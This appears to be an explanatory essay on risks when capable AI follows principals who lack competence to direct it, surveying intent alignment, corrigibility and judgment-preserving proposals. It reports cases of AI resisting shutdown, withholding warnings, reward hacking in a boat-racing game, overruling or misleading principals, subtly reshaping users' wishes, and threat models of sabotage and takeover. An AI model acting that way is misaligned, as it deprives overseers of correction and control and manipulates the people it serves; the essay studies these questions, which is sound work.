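# Risks when very capable AI follows people who lack the competence to direct it

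## What can go wrong when the person in charge is the weak point

Much AI safety research is about whether systems will do what the people in charge of them want. A system that does so can still cause harm, because those people may want the wrong thing, ask for it badly, or fail to see that the result is wrong. The harm grows with the system's abilities. A bad instruction produces a bad letter if the system only drafts letters, but it changes which patients are treated first if the system runs a hospital's schedule.

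A system's *principal* is the person or body it acts for and takes instructions from. The term comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies that law to AI and quotes a legal comment on the principal's right of control. The comment assumes the principal can assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. That may mean only that the principal has the power to do these things, not the skill to do them well, which varies greatly from person to person.

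*Competence to direct* an AI means choosing sound aims, giving instructions that serve them, and noticing when the result is wrong. A person can be bad at any one of these and still be good at the others.

The person in charge may choose a harmful aim. For example, a man with a heart condition decides to lose fifteen kilograms in a month and asks a chatbot for a diet. The diet may suit that goal perfectly, but losing weight that fast will hurt him.

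Even when a person's aim is sound, their instructions can leave out something that matters. For example, a traveller who has to be at a wedding on Saturday morning asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight that arrives on Saturday, and it books one that lands that night. Some people are reliably better at giving instructions than others. *Agentic Interactions* found that AI agents set up by different people got systematically different results, and that the person behind the agent mattered as much as the information or code the agents shared, and often more. The paper calls this skill "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it serves one's own objective.

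*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of people failing to notice errors, in which lawyers filed a court brief with six case citations that a language model had made up. The lawyers had a legitimate aim, a reasonable request and the training to look the cases up, but they didn't check them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes competence as understanding, planning and self-regulation, and the lawyers' lapse looks more like a failure of self-regulation than of understanding. So to be competent, someone directing AI needs the time and inclination to check its work as well as the knowledge to do so.

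No one is competent at everything. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out that even an experienced doctor can meet a case for which their mental picture of the illness is weak or missing. Competence also depends on the system being supervised. A statistician who catches a junior colleague's mistakes may miss those of an AI that reasons faster and further than any statistician. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, observes that supervision gets harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, and it does not rely purely on human overseers for sufficiently powerful systems.

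### The order, the intention and the informed preference

*Obedience* means carrying out an order as given, whether or not it serves what the person giving it wants. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) measures a robot's obedience as the probability that it does what the human has just ordered. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the human's own decisions. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car, which should hand over control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches on manual driving by accident. The car receives the same command both times, so a rule based only on the command cannot distinguish the two cases.

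Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several things an AI system could follow. Three matter most here: the literal instruction, the intention behind it, and what the principal would want if "rational and informed". These can differ even for a single order, such as when a woman tells an AI system to move her savings into the fund that did best last year.

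A system that follows the order literally buys the fund that did best last year, even if that fund made its money on one lucky bet.

An investor tells an AI system to buy last year's top-performing fund because she thinks last year's returns are a guide to next year's. A system that follows her intention infers that she wants her money to grow as fast as possible, so it ignores last year's ranking and buys the fund with the best prospects.

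If she also needs the money for a house in eighteen months, she would want her savings in a deposit account once she considered how far a fast-growing fund can fall in that time. A system that follows this informed preference buys no fund at all, even though she ordered one.

Hardly anyone defends following instructions literally. Gabriel illustrates the problem with King Midas, who asks that everything he touches turn to gold and gets exactly that. Similarly, a program trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Under agency law, an agent's authority extends beyond the literal instructions to what the agent reasonably understands the principal to want.

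It is therefore an agreed goal that AI should follow what people intend when their instructions fail to express it, and this would have saved the wedding guest. It helps less when the intention is itself the mistake. As Gabriel points out, a person can express an intention clearly and still be irrational or misinformed. Relying on what people do instead of what they ask for does not solve the problem, because people also choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or discounting the future too steeply.

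Gabriel raises two difficulties with solving this problem by having AI follow a person's informed preferences. First, someone has to judge how to correct the preferences the person actually shows, and if the system does this, it is deciding what the person would want with better information. Second, information does not make people good or prudent, so a fully informed person can still want to harm herself or somebody else.

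The savings example also makes the line between intention and informed preference look firmer than it is. One could describe the woman's intention as "grow my money quickly" or, more broadly, as "have enough for the house". Under the broader description, the deposit account already follows from what she intends, so the system doesn't need to consider what a wiser version of her would want. How much a system built to serve intentions can do for an incompetent principal therefore depends a good deal on how broadly it interprets those intentions.

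### Rogue systems and malicious users

Misalignment and misuse get more attention than incompetence. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss both risks for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI agents with general intelligence. A misaligned AGI has goals that differ from ours and could do catastrophic damage in pursuing them. An aligned AGI does what people want, including people who want terrible things. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing the first risk can increase the second, since many current techniques for making systems follow human goals plausibly also make them more useful to malicious people. The same reasoning applies to incompetence, because a technique that makes a system more responsive to the person directing it does so even when that person is incompetent.

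A well-meaning but incompetent principal is harder to place in the usual categories of AI risk. Shah and colleagues sort harms partly by who has bad intent. The adversary is the user in *misuse* and the AI in *misalignment*. They add *structural risks*, which arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault, and *mistakes*, in which the system causes harm without realising it. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that burns out a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

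That last category comes closest, but it covers cases where the AI doesn't know it is causing harm. When the person in charge is incompetent, the AI may foresee the damage even though the person does not. Shah and colleagues count a system as misaligned if it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, even if it hides nothing. If the developer meant it to carry out users' orders whatever the consequences, the case doesn't fit neatly into any of their four categories, and they acknowledge that the list is not exhaustive.

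The classification matters because each risk has its own defences. Developers guard against misuse by vetting users, restricting access and watching for signs of an attack, but a well-meaning principal passes these checks. To prevent misalignment, developers try to train the system on good judgments of its behaviour, which a principal who lacks competence cannot supply.

Shah and colleagues think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, can drastically reduce the risk from AI mistakes, and that mistakes are much less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or misalignment. By severe harm they mean harm on the scale of humanity, so an AI could do a lot of damage to a hospital or a pension fund without meeting their definition. Testing also depends on someone choosing the standard to test against. If the person who gave the bad order also chooses what to measure,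 the test may not reveal the problem.

### Principals who never had the competence and principals who lose it

Some people take charge of a system without ever having learned enough to direct it. Others start out able to direct it but get worse at it through using the system. The two may look alike from outside, since neither catches the system's errors. In the first case, the weakness was there before the system arrived, and training or a better choice of principal might have prevented the trouble. In the second, the system is part of the cause, so a check on the principal's ability at appointment would find nothing wrong.

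*Deskilling*, in the wide sense, is losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work that would have exercised it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses a finer set of terms, which it credits to Berzin and Topol. It limits deskilling to the erosion of an ability that someone already has. "Never-skilling" is failing to develop the ability at all, as when a medical student leaves the diagnostic reasoning to a machine. "Mis-skilling" is picking up bad reasoning from wrong output. A never-skilled doctor is hard to classify as either of the two kinds of principal, because she was never competent but the machine is still the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of deskilling in the narrow sense, in which clinicians became about 6% worse at finding tumours unaided after some months of working with AI.

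*Overreliance* means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, or delegating to it when one should not. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that overreliance is an act, while trust is a state of mind. A person short of time, for example, may rely on a system she does not much trust. *Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not flag. Automation bias can lead to overreliance, which, if repeated often enough, can contribute to a loss of skill that leaves the person in charge worse at telling when to rely on the machine.

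Ibrahim and colleagues do not treat every such loss of skill as a disaster. Few people mourn the mental arithmetic they lost to calculators, because calculators are reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Language models affect writing, reasoning and judgment, and they are not reliable across that range. If they became reliable, part of this worry would go away, but someone would still have to choose the aims. People can also fail in the opposite way, by distrusting machines and ignoring good advice. A principal who dismisses a correct warning is no better at directing the system than one who believes a false assurance.

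### Three answers and what divides them

*Intent alignment* is the position that an AI system should be trying to do what its principal wants. *Judgment-preserving alignment* makes protecting human judgment and agency a separate aim, alongside carrying out people's wishes. *Competence-building design* is meant to leave users better able to judge and act without the system than they were before.

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that AI systems should care for human judgment as a separate aim from doing what people want. They anticipate the objection that this is unnecessary because anyone who asks a system to cure cancer also implicitly wants to keep control over her own life. They reply that AI systems influence what people intend, so following those intentions doesn't protect people whose intentions have shifted under that influence.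 The main theoretical dispute between proponents of intent alignment and its critics is whether care for human judgment already follows from doing what people want.

The case for building competence starts from a different worry, which *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) describes. A system may improve what a person and a machine achieve together now while weakening what the person can do alone. How serious this is depends on whether regular use of a capable system erodes the skill needed to direct it, and whether a human check still improves the result once the machine is better than the person checking. People often delegate because it is convenient, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that making them work unaided could give up some of the benefit.

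If the person in charge gives an order that the AI system can predict will do harm, may the system disregard it, and who decides that? Allowing the system to disregard such orders protects against foolish ones, but it also weakens people's ability to stop a system that has itself gone wrong.

### The hospital director

Suppose a hospital director has seen patients wait for hours in the emergency department. The director orders the hospital's superhuman AI system, meaning one that outperforms the best human experts at the work, to halve emergency waiting times within a month. The director wants to spare patients these waits but has little grasp of statistics.

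The director thinks of "waiting times" as one number, the average, and does not see that it can fall while some patients wait much longer. Suppose that of every hundred patients, ninety have minor complaints and wait 240 minutes, while ten are seriously ill and wait 60. The average is 222 minutes. If the minor cases came to wait 100 minutes and the serious ones 210, the average would be 111, exactly half. The order would be fulfilled, but the patients in most danger would be waiting three and a half times as long as before. The director plans to judge the month by that same average, so the misunderstanding that led to the faulty instruction would also keep them from noticing the harm.

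The director also doesn't see that the waiting-time figure depends on when the clock starts and stops, and on whether the hospital counts people who give up and go home. Waiting times also go up and down by themselves. The director gave the order after an unusually bad month, so some improvement was likely whatever anyone did.

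## The case for systems that try to do what their principals want

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a deliberately narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this property *intent alignment* and gave the same definition in a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan.

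Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help an employer. The assistant may misunderstand a request or fail to foresee a side effect. He may buy apples because he believes his employer likes them, when she would rather have oranges. Christiano still counts him as aligned. Learning more about her tastes would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned, because the word describes his motives and not his knowledge or skill.

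On this definition, alignment is the problem of getting an AI to try to do the right thing. Working out which thing is right is a separate problem. An aligned system would work on that problem too, and like a person, it might get the answer wrong.

Much of the protection that intent alignment offers an incompetent principal comes from a generous reading of "wants". When other researchers questioned the definition, Christiano explained that he meant something idealised and hard to pin down, not whatever the person would say at that moment. If an assistant helping someone get what she wants fails to mention a fact that would completely change her mind, Christiano would say the assistant has made a mistake.

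### Motivation and competence

Rohin Shah, later the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, restated Christiano's idea as a way to divide the work into two problems, how to build a system that tries to do what people want and how to make it competent enough to succeed. Many researchers had instead divided the work into writing down exactly what people want and then building a machine that pursues it as effectively as possible.

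Shah thought his division had several advantages. A small error in a written goal can lead to a terrible result when a powerful machine pursues it, but he expected a small flaw in a helpful motive to do less damage. People can easily imagine someone who sincerely tries to help, but nobody can write out everything they want or calculate the best way to get it. A helpful system can also keep learning from people as it works, which is hard to fit into a scheme that fixes the goal in advance. He acknowledged that the division was informal and that researchers had done little work on it.

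Shah and Christiano both considered motivation the urgent problem. Shah argued that a system trying to help can blunder, but its blunders are much less likely to cause human extinction than the efforts of a system working against people. He allowed for exceptions, such as a well-meaning system that builds a badly motivated successor. Christiano added that the problems outside his definition seemed less urgent and probably needed quite different techniques.

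Christiano told Filan that he feared a failure in which machines do almost all the important thinking, as if every human had ten bad employees. People would understand less and less of what is going on, and they couldn't take the work back because nothing else would do it as well and the machines could stop them. Someone who gives foolish orders to a loyal system is better off, since she can still change her mind. That is a fair argument for working on motivation first, but it assumes that she notices her mistake in time to undo it.

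### What a good assistant does with a foolish order

Intent alignment differs from obedience, because an assistant that is trying to help, as Christiano's is, does not simply execute an order that looks like a mistake. People often treat the two as the same thing. *Beren's essay on obedience and alignment*, for example, describes a camp that favours "obedience and corrigibility", meaning that the system carries out instructions, does nothing else and never refuses.

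Christiano wanted an aligned system to decide whether to ask a person a question by weighing how much the choice matters to them, how sure the system is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be. If the system is booking travel for a wedding guest, for example, asking when she needs to arrive takes only a few seconds. But a system that asked about every detail would be useless, so an aligned system needs good judgment about which questions are worth the interruption.

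If the investor has mentioned that she is saving for a house, a helpful adviser would also warn her, before she buys last year's best fund, how far it could fall. Under Christiano's broad reading of "wants", an adviser who stayed silent would fail to help her, even though she never asked for advice.

Shah thought a well-motivated system would also put off irreversible actions with large effects until it understood people's values better. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who took part in the discussion, asked how the system could recognise such actions, since whether an action can be undone depends on which effects matter, and the system wouldn't yet know that. Shah replied that a rough sense would be enough. Most employees know which decisions need their manager's approval, and a system could begin with routine work and take on more as people worked out what they wanted.

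Experiments by Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, give some evidence that a machine can be careful without detailed knowledge of human values. He penalised a system for changing how well it could achieve various goals, and it behaved cautiously even when he had picked those goals at random. They don't show whether the machine would bring the right decisions to its principal, or whether the principal would make them well.

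### Corrigibility as help with decisions

*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown and to keep its principal informed and in control. Researchers often discuss it in connection with an off switch. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word much more broadly. He wants AI systems that help him find out whether he built the right AI, correct his mistakes and avoid unpleasant surprises. He also wants them to help him make better decisions, clarify his preferences and keep effective control of his resources.

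In Christiano's account of safe AI, one of the leading ones, helping a principal decide well follows from acting on her preferences. He imagines a system that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, and most overseers prefer not to be misled or surprised. If the overseer presses the off button, the system turns off because she prefers it to. A system with its own long-term plan for her welfare might calculate that she would be better off if it kept running.

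Christiano claims only that such a system will be corrigible "if we want it to be". An overseer who likes hearing bad news will get a system that reports it, but one who finds warnings tiresome may get a system that has learned to withhold them, because she prefers silence in the short term. The system could instead act on what she would prefer on reflection, but it would then rely more on its own judgment of her interests and less on her actual preferences.

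Christiano later explained that he meant systems that help as well as they can, with no minimum standard of helpfulness. A weak system could therefore be corrigible and still give its principal poor advice.

### Whether it is easier to build

A system that follows human values has to get those values right. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (Herd, 2024) argues that developers could avoid having to specify human values precisely by making the system's central goal to do what its principal means, and to check with the principal when necessary. The system could also help them find and correct its own faults as it became more capable.

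Christiano also argues that a system that has slightly wrong values and tries to preserve them will build successors with the same errors. A corrigible system with an imperfect picture of its overseer's preferences can still predict that she would want the picture improved, so it helps her improve it. *Corrigibility* compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble to either side leads back to the path, rather than along a balance beam. On this view, developers only need to get close enough for the correction to begin.

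The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, argues that the worst kinds of rogue behaviour, such as sabotage or attempting to take over the world, would flagrantly contradict most reasonable instructions. A system that follows instructions therefore avoids such behaviour without needing a complete theory of ethics. Harm from ordinary bad management is harder to prevent this way, because the instruction may call for the harmful act.

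These arguments are plausible but have had little testing. Max Harms, a researcher who wants developers to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Wiblin in an interview that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal: no benchmarks, training runs or papers. Harms also disagrees with Christiano's claim that corrigibility would emerge by itself from training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

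Training an AI to follow instructions can work against corrigibility. Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, points out that an AI whose top priority is its latest instruction has a reason to resist the next one. For example, an AI told to fetch coffee has a reason to resist a new order that would stop it from doing so. Herd suggests a ranked list of standing orders, with shutting down on request first and openness to new instructions second, but admits that this feels like "a clumsy hack".

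### Whose decision it is

There is also a case for leaving decisions with people even when a machine would decide better. If an AI follows good values instead of its principal's wishes, someone has to choose those values, and the AI has to judge when the principal has departed from them. An AI that was sure it understood its principal's interests better than she did might hide information from her or disobey a plain instruction. If she is a public official, voters or a court can hold her to account for her own decisions much more easily than they could hold a machine to account for overruling her.

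Accountability works slowly, though. A hospital's board can dismiss a director who harms patients, but usually only after the harm.

Opponents of paternalism argue that adults are entitled to make some mistakes with their own lives. Suppose a man with a heart condition wants to lose weight dangerously fast. An assistant that respects him tells him plainly what this could do to his heart and offers a slower diet, but doesn't secretly substitute it for the fast one. He may still choose badly, and a defender of intent alignment can accept that risk in order to leave him in charge of his own body.

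This works much less well for the hospital director. The dieter bears the consequences of his own choice, but the director's decision affects patients who had no part in it. Respecting the director's autonomy is no reason to let seriously ill people wait longer.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that a machine's kindness would not be enough to justify handing it control. He draws on a tradition in political philosophy that says people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. Under a kind machine, people would be like the pets of kind owners. This supports keeping the final word with humans, but it also raises a problem for intent alignment. A superintelligent system that wanted to serve its principals would still leave them unfree if it could overrule them whenever it liked, so they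 would also need the power to stop it.

### Dai's objection

Dai thought that Shah's division could be useful, but he objected to how both men ranked its parts. The division moved problems he considered crucial from "alignment" to "competence", which suggested that they could wait. These problems included helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation. He argued that even a loyal AI could do harm, since human values may fail in unfamiliar situations.

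Christiano conceded that nobody should use a definition to settle which research matters most, and said he should not have written that the excluded problems were less urgent. He still believed they were, based on rough estimates. He put the expected loss from misaligned AI at about 0.3% of the future's value per year, and guessed that work on how human values change would be about ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the two risks were comparable and put each above 20% if superhuman AI came soon. He counted about twenty people working full time on motivation and knew of nobody working full time on the corruption of values. Christiano agreed that a ratio of about ten to one would be reasonable, which would have meant about two people working on the corruption of values.

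Christiano's defence of a narrow term succeeds. If "alignment" covered everything that could make AI turn out badly, it would be of little use for planning research, and people can work on a problem whatever it is called. But his ranking rests on personal guesses that he and Dai could not reconcile, not on the definition. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that, apart from misalignment, the risk that scared him most was that humanity's own thinking about what it wants would go wrong, which is close to what Dai had been worried about. In that case, people who had gone down a bad path would be happy with where they were, and nobody outside would be there to tell them to try again.

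Shah thought instead that these problems called mostly for work on people and institutions, not on AI design. In his view, a well-motivated system would help the people in charge think about their values if they saw that they needed help. He was very pessimistic that it would do so if they did not see this. He asked where a system could get the aim of helping them anyway, if not from what its operators would want on reflection, and why anyone would use a system that acted against their wishes.

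Dai suggested making AI as good at philosophical questions as at technical ones, so that a user could ask whether some new power was likely to corrupt her. This would help someone who thought to ask, but many incompetent principals wouldn't, because they don't know what they are missing. Shah's reply is a reasonable way to divide the work between engineers and everyone else. It doesn't answer Dai's objection when the problem is the principal's own incompetence, because it leaves that problem for someone else to solve.

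### Well-meant catastrophe

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued that intent alignment is poorly defined and that, where its meaning is clear, it demands too little. AI systems can be far better than people at some things and worse at others. A system that is trying to do what its user wants could therefore misunderstand the request, pursue the wrong goal with a brilliant plan, and ruin the user.

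Kosoy's main example was an exotic one, in which an AI becomes convinced that it is in a simulation and takes irreversible steps that make sense only there. Shah agreed that this was possible but thought it would be surprising, especially if developers had trained the system to be corrigible. An AI that could predict the user's objection and went ahead anyway would not be corrigible. Kosoy answered that the AI might predict that the user would agree, because the user in the simulated world would. The real user might also agree if something had manipulated her.

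Shah's answer to the simulation story is good enough. Kosoy pointed out that even an unlikely danger can be urgent if it is grave and takes a long time to prevent, but she didn't show that this one was more likely than ordinary misalignment. But Kosoy's last point applies even without simulation or manipulation. The hospital director would also agree to a harmful plan if the AI asked for permission to carry out the order. Checking with a person gives little protection when that person doesn't understand what she is approving.

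Kosoy also gave a plainer example of how unclear the definition is. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a system infers someone's goals from her behaviour. If the system makes false assumptions about how people behave, it may infer an entirely wrong goal. One could then say that it is trying to do what she wants but is mistaken about what that is, or that it is trying to do something else. Kosoy could not see where to draw the line between the two, and suspected that the answer depended on how an observer chose to describe the system.

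Nobody in the exchange made that distinction. Christiano had said from the beginning that his definition was imprecise, and he doubted that anyone had a better one. That is a fair defence of the term as a name for a research programme. But a hospital buying a system needs some way to tell whether it is aligned, so Kosoy's objection succeeds there.

A thought experiment by Dai is even closer to the problem of incompetent principals. He imagined a perfect imitation of a well-meaning person consulting a superhuman question-answering machine. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question and destroys the world. Shah at first called this a failure of competence, because the imitation had meant no harm. Christiano said that the person and the machine, taken together, are not aligned in situations where the person would ask such a question. If he is right, the alignment of the combined system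 depends partly on the competence of the person asking the questions, so alignment and the principal's competence are harder to separate than the original division suggests.

### Recent defenders

Instruction-following still has serious defenders, including Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI. In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, Barak (2025) argues for AI systems whose only goal is to follow people's instructions, in intent as well as in words, and which report truthfully on what they do. He thinks such systems must apply people's intentions sensibly to situations nobody foresaw, but do not need to love humanity or be incapable of harm.

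Barak allows that some principals may be bad. He thinks the world can cope with some bad AI systems if the vast majority of AI computing power serves "responsible actors" and defence has the advantage over attack. He worries about governments with an endless supply of obedient agents, none of which would expose illegal spying or refuse to launch a nuclear weapon. His remedies are to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions without letting them become rubber stamps, and to have government AI put the constitution and other laws before its orders.

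These remedies deal with bad intentions better than with bad judgment. A hospital director can be honest and law-abiding but bad at statistics. People can avoid rubber-stamping recommendations only if they can tell good ones from bad ones, and Barak does not explain in his essay how they will keep that ability. In the discussion that followed, he said that a responsible person now usually reads what a chatbot or coding agent produces, which makes failures tolerable, but that he doesn't expect this to last.

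Seth Herd writes that instruction-following ties the safety of AI to "notoriously unreliable systems: humans", whose orders may be foolish or accidentally catastrophic. He proposes that the AI predict the likely results of any major request before carrying it out, which helps only as far as the AI can predict them. He also wants few people to control the most powerful systems, and expects that governments would have to ensure this. He considers instruction-following a gamble that developers will probably take anyway, and thinks the best outcome would be to use obedient AI to work out how to build AI with good values.

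In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith aims for AI that follows instructions in safe ways. He thinks this leaves more room for error than building an AI that people could trust with unlimited power. He disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI with even slightly alien motives would be fatal.

Harms goes furthest in making the principal's control the AI's only goal. He told Wilbin that most proposals treat corrigibility as a limit on some other goal, such as making the world good, and that this other goal gives the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Herd thinks Harms's target is probably better than his own, but notes that it does not solve the problem of people giving powerful systems bad orders. A supporter can reply that finding a trustworthy principal is a hard but familiar human problem, while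 an AI with the wrong goals may leave nobody able to solve anything. That is a good reason to prefer corrigible AI to rogue AI, but it does not help a hospital that has already appointed the wrong director.

### What the system would do for the hospital director

A system that simply obeyed the hospital director could halve the average emergency wait by leaving seriously ill patients to wait much longer. An intent-aligned system would recognize that the director wanted to spare patients long waits and almost certainly wouldn't want this result, so it would raise the matter before changing the order in which doctors see patients.

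The wording of the system's question would matter. If it asked whether to go ahead with the plan to halve the average wait, the director would say yes. It would do better to explain that the average can fall by half this month, but that people with suspected heart attacks would then wait three and a half hours. The director could make that choice without understanding statistics.

The system could also look for a better plan. If seriously ill patients still waited 60 minutes, the wait for minor cases would have to fall from 240 minutes to about 117 for the average to reach the target of 111. If the present staff could cut that wait only to 150 minutes, the average would still fall by more than a third, from 222 minutes to 141. The system would tell the director that this improvement is possible without making the sickest patients wait longer, and how many extra staff the target would require.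 The director could then hire more people, allow more time or accept the smaller improvement.

It would also help judge the result. It could report the two groups of patients separately, count those who gave up and went home, and compare the month with several earlier ones instead of the unusually bad one that prompted the order.

All of this follows from trying to do what the director wants. But suppose the director has promised the board to cut waits in half, and tells the system to go ahead anyway. If the director still hasn't understood what will happen to the sickest patients, the system has good reason to explain it again in another way. If the director does understand, and cares more about the promise than about the patients, then a system that only tries to do what the director wants has no reason of its own to protect them. Their protection has to come from the law, the board or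 rules the developer has built in.

A willing director may also face choices that are much harder to explain. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. The director can understand a choice between two groups of patients, but a superhuman schedule for a whole hospital might involve thousands of such choices, many with no simple description. The system would have to decide which ones to mention and how to describe them, and the director's decisions would depend heavily on what it selected.

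## The case for making human judgment something the system must protect

A year of advice from a superhuman system may do much to shape a hospital director's idea of a well-run hospital. Proposals for judgment-preserving alignment treat this kind of influence as a danger in its own right. The proposals are only loosely related: some seek to protect people's ability to form their own aims, while others seek to protect their power to achieve whatever aims they have.

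Mitelut and colleagues make this case most fully. They define agency as having valuable goals to choose from, now and in the future, and being able to achieve them.

### Intentions that the system helps to produce

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant every evening which news to read. It notices that he opens stories about burglaries, so it offers him more. A year later he asks it to find him a house in a gated community, and it finds an excellent one. The assistant has served his intentions at every step, but the news it chose helped create his wish to live in a gated community.

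Mitelut and colleagues describe the problem with two diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the *acyclic* diagram, a person's intentions guide the AI and nothing influences those intentions. In the *cyclic* diagram, arrows also run from the AI's actions to the world and from the world back to the person who judges the AI. They think most alignment research assumes the acyclic diagram, though they admit this is only their impression. That impression is a little unfair, since Wei Dai and Paul Christiano were arguing about the corruption of human values in 2018.

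Their stronger claim is that a system built to satisfy people will tend to change them, because simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than complicated ones. They also doubt that people would notice. According to one theory in neuroscience, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what their brain expected. People can have that feeling even when something else caused the result. But much of this research concerns movements and simple choices that take about a second, so it is weak evidence about how someone comes to want a house. Studies of real users, such as Anthropic's study of conversations with its chatbot Claude, are better evidence of whether AI systems change people's judgment.

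A defender of intent alignment can reply that nobody wants an assistant to secretly reshape their wishes. On Christiano's generous reading of "wants", the news assistant failed the man if he would have objected had he known what it was doing. Mitelut and colleagues partly agree. They would accept an intent-aligned system whose task included preserving people's long-term agency.

That leaves a smaller disagreement about slow changes that the person approves of all along. A year ago, the man might have been dismayed by the gated community where he is now happy. Telling the system to do what he wants doesn't settle whether it should follow his earlier wishes or his current ones. A separate aim of keeping his options open would at least give the system some guidance that doesn't depend on his current wishes.

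### A separate term in the objective

An AI system's *objective* is the quantity it tries to maximize. Mitelut and colleagues want this objective to have two parts, one for what the person intends and one for her agency.

They begin with the goals open to one person at time t, and write them g₁, g₂ and so on. They count only goals that are good for her. The function f scores each goal by how much it would add to her long-term well-being and how able she is to achieve it. Her total freedom, F, is the sum of these scores:

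Fₜ = f(g₁,ₜ) + f(g₂,ₜ) + …

An action a can change the scores, and the function K gives the new total, Fₜ₊₁. In a plain total, a large gain in one goal can hide the loss of another. Suppose a student could become a nurse or a musician, and each goal scores 10. If an AI careers adviser raises nursing to 25 and lowers music to 2, her total rises from 20 to 27, even though she has nearly lost the chance to become a musician.

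Mitelut and colleagues therefore propose a second version, K′, that penalises losses:

K′(Fₜ, a) = Σᵢ Uᵢ(a) × f(gᵢ,ₜ₊₁)

The sign Σᵢ means adding up over all her goals, which i numbers. Uᵢ(a) is 1 if goal i scores at least as high after the action as before. If the goal has lost ground, Uᵢ(a) is ζᵢ (zeta), a number that sets how heavily the loss counts. A third version, Kʷ, does the same sum for every person whom the action affects. The system then chooses the action that makes this total largest:

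E_AI(H_evaluation(a), I) + Kʷ(Fₜ, a)

Here I is what the person intends, H_evaluation(a) is the rating she would give the action, and E_AI is the system's estimate of that rating given her intention. The first part is intent alignment and the second is the protection of agency.

The penalty does not allow for losses of agency that no economic gain could make up for, although Mitelut and colleagues say it does. It multiplies whatever remains of a goal by ζ, for which they give no range. If ζ is a half, the student's total after the advice is 25 plus 1, which is still better than 20. If ζ is minus 5, the total is 25 minus 10, so the system rejects the advice. But if the advice wipes out her music entirely, its score is zero, which stays zero when multiplied by minus 5. Her total is then 25, and the system goes ahead even though the same penalty stopped it from doing less damage.

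One could repair the formula by subtracting an amount that grows with the size of each loss. Somebody would still have to decide how large to make that amount and how to weigh it against what the person asked for. The mistake shows how easily a protection can go wrong once someone writes it down, but it doesn't refute Mitelut and colleagues' case for a separate term, because they offer the formula only as a high-level framework.

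A more common objection is that nobody could calculate such a term. A system that compared a thousand hospital schedules, for a hundred patients with ten goals each, would have to make a million estimates to look one step ahead. Mitelut and colleagues agree that an exact calculation may be infeasible. As a shortcut, they suggest checking each action against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They also concede that the extra work would slow AI down, and think this might usefully restrain its development.

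People and machines both make decisions without working out every consequence, so the difficulty of the calculation is not a decisive objection. Who does the estimating matters more. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more and more of it, because people will not be able to follow the effects of very complicated actions. Protecting human judgment would then depend on a machine's judgment of which goals are good for people. The Declaration reduces this problem, because people wrote it and can read it. But it deals with wrongs like slavery and arbitrary arrest, and a system could respect every article while its users slowly stopped thinking for themselves.

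### Four equally good options

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations to show how a well-meaning system might narrow a person's choices. In the first, a simulated person chooses at random among four actions. One gives a reward of 1 every time, one gives 4 a quarter of the time, one gives 10 a tenth of the time, and one gives 100 a hundredth of the time, so all four have the same average reward. An AI watches 10,000 choices and estimates the value of each action by *temporal-difference learning*, here moving its estimate for an action a tenth of the way towards each new reward.

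The person has no preference among the four actions, so an AI that had learned this would favour each of them 25% of the time. Over ten runs, the AI favoured them 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. These differences come from luck, because an occasional large reward makes the AI's estimate of an action too high for a while, and the estimate falls too low between large rewards.

The AI in that simulation only watches. The second simulation has no AI, and the value the person places on each action drifts at random. After 10,000 steps, the person still chooses all four actions at similar rates.

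The third simulation adds an AI that recommends the action it estimates the person values most. Each recommendation raises the value the person places on that action by one two-hundredth of the size of the random drift. By the end, the person chooses that action almost every time.

Nudges this small can matter because they accumulate, while random changes mostly cancel out. Ten thousand random steps of size 1 typically move a value about 100 from its starting point. Ten thousand nudges of 0.005 in the same direction add 50, and each nudge makes the AI more likely to recommend the same action again. An AI that knew only the person's starting values also narrowed the choices, but less.

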